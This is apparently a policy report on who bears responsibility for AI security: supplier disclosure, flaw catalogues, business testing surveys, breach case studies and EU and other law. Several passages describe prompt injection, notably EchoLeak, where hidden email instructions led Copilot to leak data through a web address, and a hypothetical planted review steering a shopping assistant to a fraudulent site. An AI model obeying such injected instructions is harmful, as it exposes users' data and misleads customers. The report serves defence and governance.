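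Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with a smaller set of information that companies could supply now, such as a model's name, version, supplier, origin and lineage. Many of the largest developers treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so some entries would often be blank. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to record each gap explicitly. A retailer that sees "data origin: not disclosed" knows the information is missing and can limit the assistant's access accordingly.

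Friedman and Leiserson call practical use of AI bills of materials "nascent". The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now describe models and datasets, and several companies sell tools that produce the lists. Friedman and Leiserson also know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI bills of materials internally, but they don't estimate how many products have one.

Even a complete list would describe what the assistant contains, not how it behaves. An agent may also connect to new tools while it runs, and these wouldn't be on the list. The G7 guidance includes an element for security metrics, where a supplier could enter the success rate of prompt injection. But the guidance doesn't specify a test, so each supplier could choose one that its product passes easily.

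### Reporting and cataloguing flaws

When a researcher reports a security flaw in ordinary software, an authorised organisation, often the vendor, gives it a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue funded by the US government. The entry identifies the product and the affected versions, so a scanning program can match it against a firm's software bills of materials (SBOMs) and identify what the firm needs to update.

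This system can handle a flaw in an AI product when the flaw is in the software around the model. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security reported such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and place confidential data in a web address that the employee's software opened automatically. Microsoft entered the flaw in the catalogue as CVE-2025-32711 and repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The repair closed one route for stealing data but did not remove the model's tendency to confuse data with instructions.

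The catalogue is poorly suited to flaws in the model's own behaviour. Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that, when planted in a product review, makes the retailer's assistant recommend a fraudulent website in 3% of attempts. If the developer tries the sentence 20 times, it has a 54% chance (0.97 to the power of 20) of seeing nothing wrong and may reject the report.

If the developer does confirm the flaw, it may struggle to list the affected versions, because other firms may have trained the model further and the same sentence may work on competitors' models. Retraining might cut the sentence's success rate from 3% to 0.3%, and a catalogue that lists versions as either affected or unaffected has no obvious way to record that. An attacker could also reword the sentence, and giving each wording its own number would add too many entries to the catalogue. Nobody could work out what to update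 from a single number covering all prompt injection.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a separate system for reporting AI flaws. It would include a standard report form, reporting programmes that accept harmful behaviour as well as software bugs, and a central body that passes each report to every developer whose models may share the flaw. This would address flaws that affect several companies, but developers would still have to agree on how low an attack's success rate must be before they call a flaw fixed.

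Many companies already accept some reports of security flaws. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 30 agents had a vulnerability disclosure programme or a bug bounty, which pays researchers for the flaws they find. These programmes may still exclude prompt injection, as almost all the vendors in Security Boulevard's account did.

Model developers vary widely in how they monitor their models after release. Wan and colleagues assessed companies on seven indicators of this monitoring, including a bug bounty, a process for reporting flaws, disclosure of major security incidents, and a policy on legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Companies met 43% of these indicators on average, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. A researcher who fears a lawsuit may not report a flaw, leaving the developer and its customers unable to respond to it.

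### Disclosure against secrecy

Developers can reasonably argue that security details help attackers. Nasr and colleagues, for example, broke the MELON defence more often when they knew its design. But most of their attacks succeeded without that knowledge, so a buyer could not rely on secrecy for protection.

Attackers who know how a prompt injection filter works can search for text that it misses. The same disclosure should do little harm to a well-designed cryptographic system, because cryptographers have long followed a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883: a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A prompt injection filter has no key, so its owner cannot restore its security by changing one.

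The retailer needs the success rate, the number of attempts and the tools the agent had during the test. A developer can publish all of these while withholding the details that would help attackers most, such as the wording of the attacks. Wan and colleagues argue that even some information about defences is safe to share. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they guard against theft of their models' weights. These included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers believe such disclosures do little or no harm to security, although they did not test that.

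Trade secrets explain more of developers' reluctance to disclose their training data. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from revealing their sources. Neither reason has much to do with protecting customers from attack. IBM earned every point for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, so a company can publish this information and stay in business. But IBM's example may not persuade the leading developers, because IBM estimated the cost of one of its models at only $10 million, and a company that has spent far more may have more to lose from imitators.

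Secrecy also contributes to the market failure that Anderson described by keeping buyers from recognising a more secure product. Developers may disclose more when their customers want the information. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than double the average of those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers look for assurances because they take on some of a model's risks. The comparison is weak evidence, since one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39.

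### Confidential reports and independent testers

A developer can also release different amounts of information to different people. The firm that built the retailer's assistant might publish the overall success rates of attacks, give customers a confidential report on the tasks where attacks worked best, and let independent testers examine the whole system and the attack texts. The retailer could then learn that the assistant is vulnerable when it reads email, without the firm publishing instructions for exploiting it.

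Customers can also ask narrow questions. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants to avoid AI systems built on data collected without privacy protections. It could ask the supplier for a signed statement that the data meet the company's requirements, or for an assessment by an outside firm, and the supplier would not have to reveal its full list of sources. A signed statement is only as reliable as the supplier's records and honesty, so Friedman and Leiserson would rely partly on contract law and on penalties for false claims. They also warn that vague requirements would give suppliers too little reason to collect good data.

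Confidential reports favour customers with bargaining power. A bank can refuse to sign until it has read the penetration test report, while a small retailer on a standard contract may receive only the certificate. A customer that gets the report usually has to keep it secret, so it cannot compare results with other customers or warn them about a weakness. Competing suppliers may also use different tests, which makes their reports hard to compare.

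Independent testers could solve part of this problem by examining many products in the same way and publishing comparable summaries. So far, few companies provide evidence of such testing. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 model developers named the outside parties they hired to assess risks. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents, all three made by Anthropic or OpenAI. A developer that chooses and pays its testers can also limit what they examine, and the testers' findings become less reliable each time the model changes.

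Shoppers get the least information from these arrangements. ETSI expects the retailer to pass warnings on to them, but a retailer that learns of a weakness from a confidential report may not be free to describe it. It can still protect its customers without explaining why, for example by disconnecting the assistant from their order records until the supplier deals with the flaw.

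## Do businesses assess and test the AI they deploy?

A retailer that learns little from its supplier about an AI assistant can still examine the assistant and restrict what it can access. In the hypothetical comparison of 10,000 customers, relying on businesses was cheaper than a developer's fix only if at least 70% of them limited their system's access. Three recent surveys covered related practices, but in very different groups of respondents.

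### Who answered, and what they said

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 804 people in 92 countries, conducted between August and October 2025. Just over two-thirds were senior executives, including 316 heads of information security, so the respondents probably came mostly from organisations large enough to employ one.

The UK government has better evidence about ordinary firms. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the technology ministry (DSIT) and the Home Office, covers a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses, which the research company Ipsos questioned between August and December 2025. Ipsos weighted the answers to represent UK businesses, but left out sole traders and firms with no computing or online presence.

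For IBM's latest Cost of a Data Breach report, the research firm Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). IBM paid for the study, analysed the results and sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour. The news site Emerging Europe points out this conflict of interest in *Policy without control* (2026). Ponemon did not choose the organisations at random, and its researchers think the sample leans towards those with more mature security programmes.

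| Survey | Practice | Share that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | A process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment | 64% |
| World Economic Forum | Periodic reviews, not just a single assessment | 40% |
| DSIT and the Home Office | Security practices or processes for AI risks, among firms using, adopting or considering AI | 24% |
| IBM | Access controls on AI models and data | 40% |
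| IBM | Strict approval process for AI deployments | 38% |
| IBM | A finished AI governance policy | 32% |
| IBM | Red-teaming | 25% |

The World Economic Forum's 64% is the most encouraging figure, but the Forum asked only whether organisations had "a process in place". An organisation could answer yes whether a manager had filed the supplier's security certificate or a team had spent two weeks attacking the AI assistant. Only IBM's 25% refers specifically to red-teaming, and the organisations in its sample probably test more than most.

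The British figure is hard to compare with the others because it includes firms that were only considering AI. About 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering it, and 24% of that group, or about 7% of all businesses, had security practices for AI. Since 21% of all businesses had already adopted some AI tools, at most about 35% of adopters had such practices, even if all the firms with them were adopters. That is half the 70% in the invented comparison. Some adopters may only use a chatbot to polish emails, though, and would gain little from a formal process.

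In the Forum's survey, the share of organisations with an assessment process rose from 37% to 64% in a year, but in IBM's, the share with strict approvals fell from 45% to 38%. Emerging Europe cautions that Ponemon draws a new sample for the IBM survey each year, so the fall does not show that any particular organisation dropped its approvals. The share that carry out red-teaming rose slightly, from 22% to 25%.

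IBM's data also suggest that basic controls matter. *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (IBM, 2026) reports that attacks on AI models or applications affected 21% of the organisations, and that 92% of those victims lacked proper access controls for AI. If IBM defined access controls the same way throughout, nearly half of the other organisations had them, compared with 8% of the victims. But the real difference could be smaller, because managers who have just investigated an attack may judge their controls more harshly than other managers do.

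### Large firms and small ones

DSIT and the Home Office do not break down the 24% by firm size, but they do for a closely related task, reviewing the security risks that suppliers pose.

| Size of UK business | Reviews immediate suppliers | Reviews the wider supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Micro (1 to 9 employees) | 12% | 5% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 22% | 10% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 30% | 13% |
| Large (250 or more) | 48% | 24% |

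If a retailer buys its AI assistant from a software firm, the company that trained the model is part of the retailer's wider supply chain. About three-quarters of large firms and 95% of micro firms do not formally review suppliers in this wider chain. Large firms also have more AI to review, since 45% had adopted AI tools, compared with 21% of all businesses.

The Forum found a similar divide. Of the organisations that considered themselves highly resilient to cyber attacks, 71% regularly reviewed the security of their AI tools, compared with 20% of those that considered their resilience insufficient. Organisations with small revenues were twice as likely as those with large revenues to consider their resilience insufficient, and 46% of the small-revenue group lacked security skills, compared with 29% of the large-revenue group. However, the two surveys' size categories are not always comparable.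 When the Forum sorts employers by headcount, its small group includes firms with up to 1,000 staff, many of which the UK government would call large.

Interviews for the British survey show that a review can achieve little. When a medium-sized wholesale or retail firm was choosing a new customer database, the interviewee pointed out that the product did not support multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. The firm bought it anyway, and could still truthfully report in a survey that it had assessed the product.

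Another interviewee, from a small utilities or production business, said its website chatbot was "very restricted" and could do little more than repeat what was on the site. The firm may never have tested for prompt injection, but an attacker who took control of the chatbot would gain very little.

### AI tools that the business never approved

A review of approved products misses "shadow AI", the AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. For example, a clerk might paste the customer list into a free chatbot.

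According to The National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, "authorized or not", and 67% of users did so through non-company accounts. The figures come from the 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report by Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services. Verdict, a technology news site, presents the 45% as the share using unapproved tools, but Verizon's wording includes approved ones.

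The 67% figure is more useful for judging security, because an employer cannot set permissions or read logs in an employee's personal account. If the same percentage applies to regular users, about 30% of all employees regularly use AI through personal accounts. Employees most often uploaded source code, which can reveal weaknesses in a company's software and sometimes contains passwords.

IBM (2025) found that 20% of organisations had incidents involving unapproved AI, known as shadow AI. In IBM's next report the figure rose to 43%, which is probably also a share of organisations. About half of the latest incidents led to the loss or compromise of data. Only 29% of the organisations regularly audited for unapproved AI, so some of the others may have had incidents they never noticed.

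Emerging Europe argues that businesses should start by finding out which AI tools their staff use, because a written policy will not show who is using a personal chatbot. It suggests checking network traffic, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. A small retailer could check a year of expense claims in an afternoon, but they would not show the use of free tools.

### EchoLeak: a flaw in a vendor's assistant

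The surveys cannot show whether better checks would have stopped a particular attack. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 give some indication, because investigators or the companies involved have published what went wrong.

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have let an attacker steal data by sending an employee an email, without the employee clicking anything. Windows Central reports that Copilot's default configuration left users exposed. Microsoft was responsible for both the product and its defaults.

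For months, customers had no way of knowing about the flaw. Aim Security's researchers reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, according to Information Security Buzz, and published an advisory in June that rated it critical. Keeping the flaw secret until it was fixed was sensible, but a business that reviewed Copilot in March could have followed every recommended step and still concluded that the product was safe.

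Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that no customers were affected. If so, the theft that the researchers had shown to be possible did not happen to any of them. But Microsoft had a commercial reason to reassure customers, who could not easily check the claim.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen keys to other companies' data

Drift is an AI chat agent that talks to potential buyers on a company's website. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. For each connection, Drift holds an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program access another without a password.

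Attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). They later reached Drift's cloud systems and stole its customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who are investigators at Google, report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to copy large volumes of records from Salesforce, then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's security business, Mandiant, also worked for Salesloft on the case.

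The attackers stole the access that customers had given Drift, so they would have got in even if Drift's chatbot had resisted every prompt injection. The main failures were in how Salesloft protected its accounts and its customers' tokens. Salesforce's own software was not at fault. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or why it stored the tokens where the attackers could reach them.

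On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, which closed that route for every customer at once. Customers still had to search their own records for exposed passwords, replace them and check whether anyone had used them.

The early warnings were also incomplete. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of accounts, and advised every Drift customer to treat all connected tokens as possibly stolen. A customer that relied on the first message could have responded several days late.

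CyberScoop reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected. These organisations paid for the clean-up, and the people named in their sales and support records, most of whom had probably never heard of Drift, lost some of their privacy.

### McHire: a guessable password on a recruitment chatbot

McDonald's restaurants in the US collect job applicants' details through Olivia, a chatbot on the McHire website, which another company, Paradox.ai, built and ran. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in to a forgotten test account with the username and password "123456". They then found that changing an identification number in a request would bring up another applicant's record, a type of flaw called an IDOR. They describe both flaws in *Would You Like an IDOR With That?* (2025).

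Together, the flaws exposed up to 64 million records. The researchers reported them to both companies on 30 June, and Paradox.ai had fixed them by the next day. It said that only the researchers had viewed applicants' data through the account.

Carroll and Curry found both flaws in only a few hours, and neither involved how the model worked. A routine penetration test would probably have found them. Paradox.ai should have done one before offering the product, and McDonald's was large enough to insist on seeing the results or to hire its own testers. The applicants could do little to protect themselves, because they may have had no other way to apply, and anyone who withheld a phone number might have missed an interview.

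### Vercel: one employee's AI tool

Vercel runs websites for other companies. In April 2026 it disclosed that attackers had entered some of its internal systems through Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used. Vercel said the attackers used the tool to take over the employee's Google work account (Paganini, 2026, *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed*).

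Malicious software that steals login details infected Context.ai around February, according to the security company Trend Micro. The attackers obtained tokens that Context.ai held for Google accounts and used them to get into the employee's account, and from there into Vercel's systems. They could read customers' environment variables, the settings a program loads when it starts, which often include passwords and keys.

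The attackers used valid permissions and did not need a flaw in Vercel's platform, as the security company Field Effect explains in *Vercel confirms supply-chain breach linked to third-party AI tool* (2026). They could read only the variables not marked as sensitive. If Vercel had treated every variable as sensitive by default, it would have protected customers who had never thought about the setting.

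Context.ai was responsible for securing its own systems, which were infected, and Vercel was responsible for deciding which outside tools could connect to staff accounts. Vercel's customers had the least chance of preventing the breach. They had no dealings with Context.ai, and even a complete bill of materials for Vercel's product would not have listed Context.ai, because it was a tool used by an employee rather than part of the product. Vercel published its bulletin on 19 April, after someone had publicly claimed to have the stolen data and tried to sell it. Only some customers were known to be exposed, and they would have had to replace any exposed passwords and keys.

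### Which checks would have helped

The four cases differ in what a careful business could have found before the attack and in how much it could have limited the damage.

| Case | What a check by the business could have found | How the business could have limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Probably nothing, without specialist researchers | Keep outside email away from Copilot |
| Salesloft Drift | Weak protection of tokens, if Salesloft had answered detailed questions | Let Drift reach fewer records; keep passwords out of support cases |
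| McHire | Both flaws, with an ordinary penetration test | Delete old applications |
| Vercel | The connection to Context.ai, with an inventory of staff tools | Restrict which tools can connect to staff accounts |

Limits on access would have helped in every case, even where testing would have found nothing, but they can make AI less useful. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* notes this drawback of controls such as a Microsoft setting that stops Copilot from processing outside email. A retailer that switched it on could no longer ask Copilot to summarise customers' emailed complaints. Deleting old job applications, by contrast, would have very little downside for McDonald's.

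Customers could not repair the original weakness in any of the four cases. Microsoft, Salesloft and Paradox.ai had to fix their own products, which supports making developers mainly responsible for flaws that all their customers share. But the responsibility fell mostly on firms that build and run products, not on those that train models. Only EchoLeak depended on a model's tendency to confuse instructions with data. Better model training would not have prevented the other three breaches, which involved stolen tokens, a bad password and too much trust in an outside tool.

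IBM's broader figures are consistent with this. The most common causes of AI incidents in its sample were compromised plug-ins, applications and software connections (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (also 27%). Organisations had similar rates of incidents whether they used open-source AI or bought it from a vendor. However, prompt injection was among the most expensive kinds of incident, at an average of $5.89 million, so businesses should guard against it as well as protect their passwords and tokens.

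Assigning each duty to the party with control works fairly well for deciding who should have made each repair, but less well for warnings, because the party with the information often had reasons to delay or did not yet understand the attack. Informing end users would have prevented almost nothing. The employee whose Copilot read a malicious email had no suspicious action to refuse, and the people whose details were in the Salesforce records had no part in deciding to connect Drift.

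### Why published breaches are not a fair sample

Researchers looked for flaws in Copilot and McHire, which both belong to famous companies, and published what they found. Vercel's breach became public after someone offered the data for sale. A small retailer's assistant could leak a few hundred addresses without researchers examining it or anyone publicly offering the data for sale.

Many victims do not disclose attacks. In the British survey, only 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to anybody outside the firm. Google thought the Drift theft might have affected more than 700 organisations, but only 22 had confirmed it by early September 2025. A count based on public statements would therefore have captured about 3% of the possible victims, though some of the rest may have escaped harm.

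Other attacks leave little evidence and are harder to recognise than the theft of a database. If a poisoned review made the retailer's assistant recommend a worse product, shoppers would buy it, and the retailer might never connect a rise in returns with an attack. Attacks that change what an AI system recommends or does are therefore probably underrepresented in published cases compared with data theft.

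Successful prevention is even harder to see. A firm that refused to connect Drift to its support records in 2024 avoided the theft without producing an incident report, and IBM's study could include only firms that had been breached. To learn how much assessment and testing reduce losses, researchers would need to follow similar businesses that assess and test to different degrees, and count both failed and successful attacks.

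## What the law requires of each party, and who pays after a breach

Few firms test their AI thoroughly unless they have to. The law can pressure them in two ways: regulators can require security measures in advance, and courts can order someone to pay after a failure. The European Union's AI Act takes the first approach and assigns duties by role, but its most detailed security duties do not yet apply.

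### Which parts of the AI Act bind now

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I), and others are used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement (Annex III). *Regulating AI Agents* points out that an AI agent is not necessarily high-risk. The retailer's shopping assistant, for example, falls into neither group, even if it can read every customer's address and pay refunds.

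| Article | Who has the duty | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Give deployers instructions, including the expected level of security | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | Make the system accurate, robust and secure | Same dates |
| 25 | Anyone who rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes a system | Take over the provider's duties if the result is high-risk | Same dates |
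| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, oversee, monitor and keep logs | Same dates |
| 50 | Providers and deployers of chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems | Tell people that AI is involved | 2 August 2026 |
| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Test and secure the model; report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also clarified an exemption for existing products. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. AI products change often, so many exemptions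 may be short, but the rule gives providers a reason to put off redesigns that would make their products safer.

Article 50 already covers the retailer's assistant. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counts four disclosure duties in it, two for providers and two for deployers. The provider of a chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The software firm that sells the assistant therefore has to build in the notice rather than leave it to the retailer. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small firms. The notice does not have to mention prompt injection or any other weakness.

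Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The official text still places this duty on companies, although Cooley, a law firm, describes the Omnibus as shifting it towards the Commission and national governments. As Lewis Silkin (2026) explains, companies do not have to achieve a specific result, so the retailer could comply with a modest training programme and a record of who attended.

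Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them in tests, and to reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the public. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must also secure the model and its physical infrastructure, and may follow a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Act contains little on malicious misuse of agents, while the code requires extensive measures. Because these rules cover large-scale dangers, a hidden instruction that cost one retailer $10,000 would be unlikely to count as a systemic risk.

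A separate provision, Article 53 of the EU AI Act, is more useful day to day. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to describe their models' capabilities and limitations to firms that build products on them. Under the ETSI standard, buyers mostly have to find this out for themselves.

### What the high-risk rules will add

Article 15 will require providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists the attacks that their defences must address where appropriate: poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. The list does not name prompt injection, but the article also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a weakness to alter a system's use or output, which is what prompt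 injection does.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. The wording creates one clear difficulty, because a provider whose system resists 98% of attacks cannot tell from the word "appropriate" whether it may sell that system.

The European Commission's *Article 13* could give businesses facts that many suppliers now withhold. It requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A provider that knew its recruitment program obeyed hidden text in some CVs would have to disclose this, whereas ETSI only recommends disclosure. But Article 13 does not prescribe a common test, so a buyer may still be unable to compare two suppliers.

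The deployer must use the system as instructed and appoint trained people with the authority to oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to:

- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- suspend the system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights;
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities;
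- tell workers about high-risk systems in the workplace, and tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

Article 26 does not require deployers to test a system's security before using it, although the voluntary ETSI standard does. A deployer could follow inadequate instructions and still comply with the article.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

A technical standard could make "appropriate" more precise. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five kinds of weakness in Article 15. It also covers red-teaming, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and the criteria for passing a test. Its definitions include direct and indirect prompt injection, but the clause on threats to generative AI is only about a page long.

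The draft accepts that no provider can eliminate every risk. If a security technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This is realistic for prompt injection, but it makes the provider the first to judge whether its own justification is adequate.

The draft does not cover conventional security, so following it would not have fixed the guessable password at McHire, even though recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

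The public enquiry began on 7 May 2026, according to the draft's catalogue entry, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). DIN (2026), the German standards body, accepted comments until 15 July. The text was still a draft then, so following it did not give providers the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a "harmonised" standard. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies announced an exceptional shortcut for AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, they can skip the final vote and leave reviewers' comments for the next version. If this draft takes that route, providers may have a standard before December 2027, but one with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

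### Worked case: a retailer adapts a program to screen job applicants

Suppose the retailer operates in the EU and buys a finished program that ranks job applicants. Once the high-risk duties apply, the supplier is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

The retailer then trains the program's model further on ten years of its own hiring decisions. This is a "substantial modification" because the supplier did not plan for it when assessing the program, and it affects the program's accuracy and security. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the retailer replaces the supplier as the provider of the modified system.

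| Duty | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks and keep technical documentation | Supplier | Retailer |
| Make the system robust and secure | Supplier | Retailer |
| Assess compliance before use and register the system | Supplier | Retailer |
| Write the instructions | Supplier | Retailer, for its own recruiters |
| Oversee, monitor and keep logs | Retailer | Retailer |
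| Tell applicants and workers about the system | Retailer | Retailer |
| Report serious incidents | Retailer tells the supplier and the authorities; the supplier also reports | Retailer reports to the authorities |
| Meet the rules for general-purpose models | Model developer | Model developer |

The retailer could end up in the same position without any training. If it bought a general writing assistant and instructed it to rank applicants, it would have changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one. A manager could do this with a few paragraphs of instructions and might not realise that the company had taken on a manufacturer's duties.

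The original provider must help the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But a provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A company that sells a general assistant can easily add that restriction to its terms, and the retailer would then have to prove the security of a model it cannot inspect.

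Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and access it needs. The retailer should therefore get that agreement before changing anything, and abandon the plan if the supplier refuses.

The retailer almost certainly would not become the provider of the underlying model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that it would have to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk to do so. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a test under which a modification creates a new model if it uses a third as much computation as the original training.

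An invented example shows how high that threshold is. Suppose the model was trained on 7 trillion tokens, and the retailer trains it further on 5,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, for a total of 15 million tokens. For the same model, computation rises roughly in line with the amount of text, so the threshold would be about 2.3 trillion tokens. The retailer could repeat its training more than 150,000 times before reaching it.

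### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), covers ordinary software faults like the one at McHire. It applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not it contains AI. Manufacturers must assess security risks, choose secure default settings and list their software's main components in a bill of materials. They must also provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

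The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users, so fewer customers should wait months to learn of a flaw that criminals are already using.

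Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for recruitment systems. The Digital Omnibus confirms that a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. A supplier can therefore do some of the work once for both laws.

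The Cyber Resilience Act suits AI less well in two respects. It covers remote services only when they form part of a product, so a chatbot that customers use only through a web browser may fall outside it. It also requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, but every product built on a language model is vulnerable to prompt injection. Manufacturers will probably argue that the requirement depends on the product's risk assessment, and that limits on an agent's tools stop attackers from using prompt injection to do serious harm. If regulators accept this argument, they will have a reason to insist on such limits.

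### The United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea

The United States has no general federal law on AI security. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) that this power covers careless data security. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the largest models. They must explain how they protect unreleased model weights and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not cover the retailer or a typical software firm that builds on somebody else's model.

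The UK's AI security code is voluntary, but its data protection law requires organisations to take appropriate measures to protect personal data, including data they process for somebody else. In October 2025 the UK data regulator fined the outsourcing group Capita £14 million over a 2023 breach. It imposed part of the fine on a subsidiary that handled pension data for other organisations. A firm that runs a retailer's chatbot could be fined on the same principle.

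South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, including hiring systems, to manage risks, arrange human supervision and keep records. Developers of models above a computing threshold must manage risks and monitor incidents. However, the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which could be less than a single red-team exercise would cost a large developer.

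### When somebody can claim for a defective AI product

Regulators' fines do not compensate people harmed by a breach, but some of those people can claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

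ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in a French trade publication, explains that the directive makes software a product. A company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, is a manufacturer and is liable even if it was not at fault. The victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take account of relevant cybersecurity requirements. Several rules help victims of attacks:

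- A manufacturer remains liable for a missing security update while the product is under its control.
- A criminal's part in the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes for the defect.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of harm.
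- The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. ActuIA stresses that the directive still does not cover financial losses.

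| What the attacker makes the product do | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A smart oven overheats and burns a shopper's kitchen | Yes |
| A personal agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| A retailer's assistant reveals a shopper's address | Not for the leak alone |
| A personal agent sends a shopper's savings to a thief | No |
| An accounts assistant pays a false invoice for $10,000 | No |

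The directive therefore does little about leaks and theft, although these are the main dangers from an attack on the retailer's assistants.

Prompt injection may also raise disputes over what counts as a "defect". A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but researchers have known about prompt injection for years, so the manufacturer would more likely argue that people cannot expect a level of safety that no product offers. A victim could answer that the defect was the decision to let a vulnerable model delete photographs without a backup, rather than the vulnerability itself. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments under the new rules.

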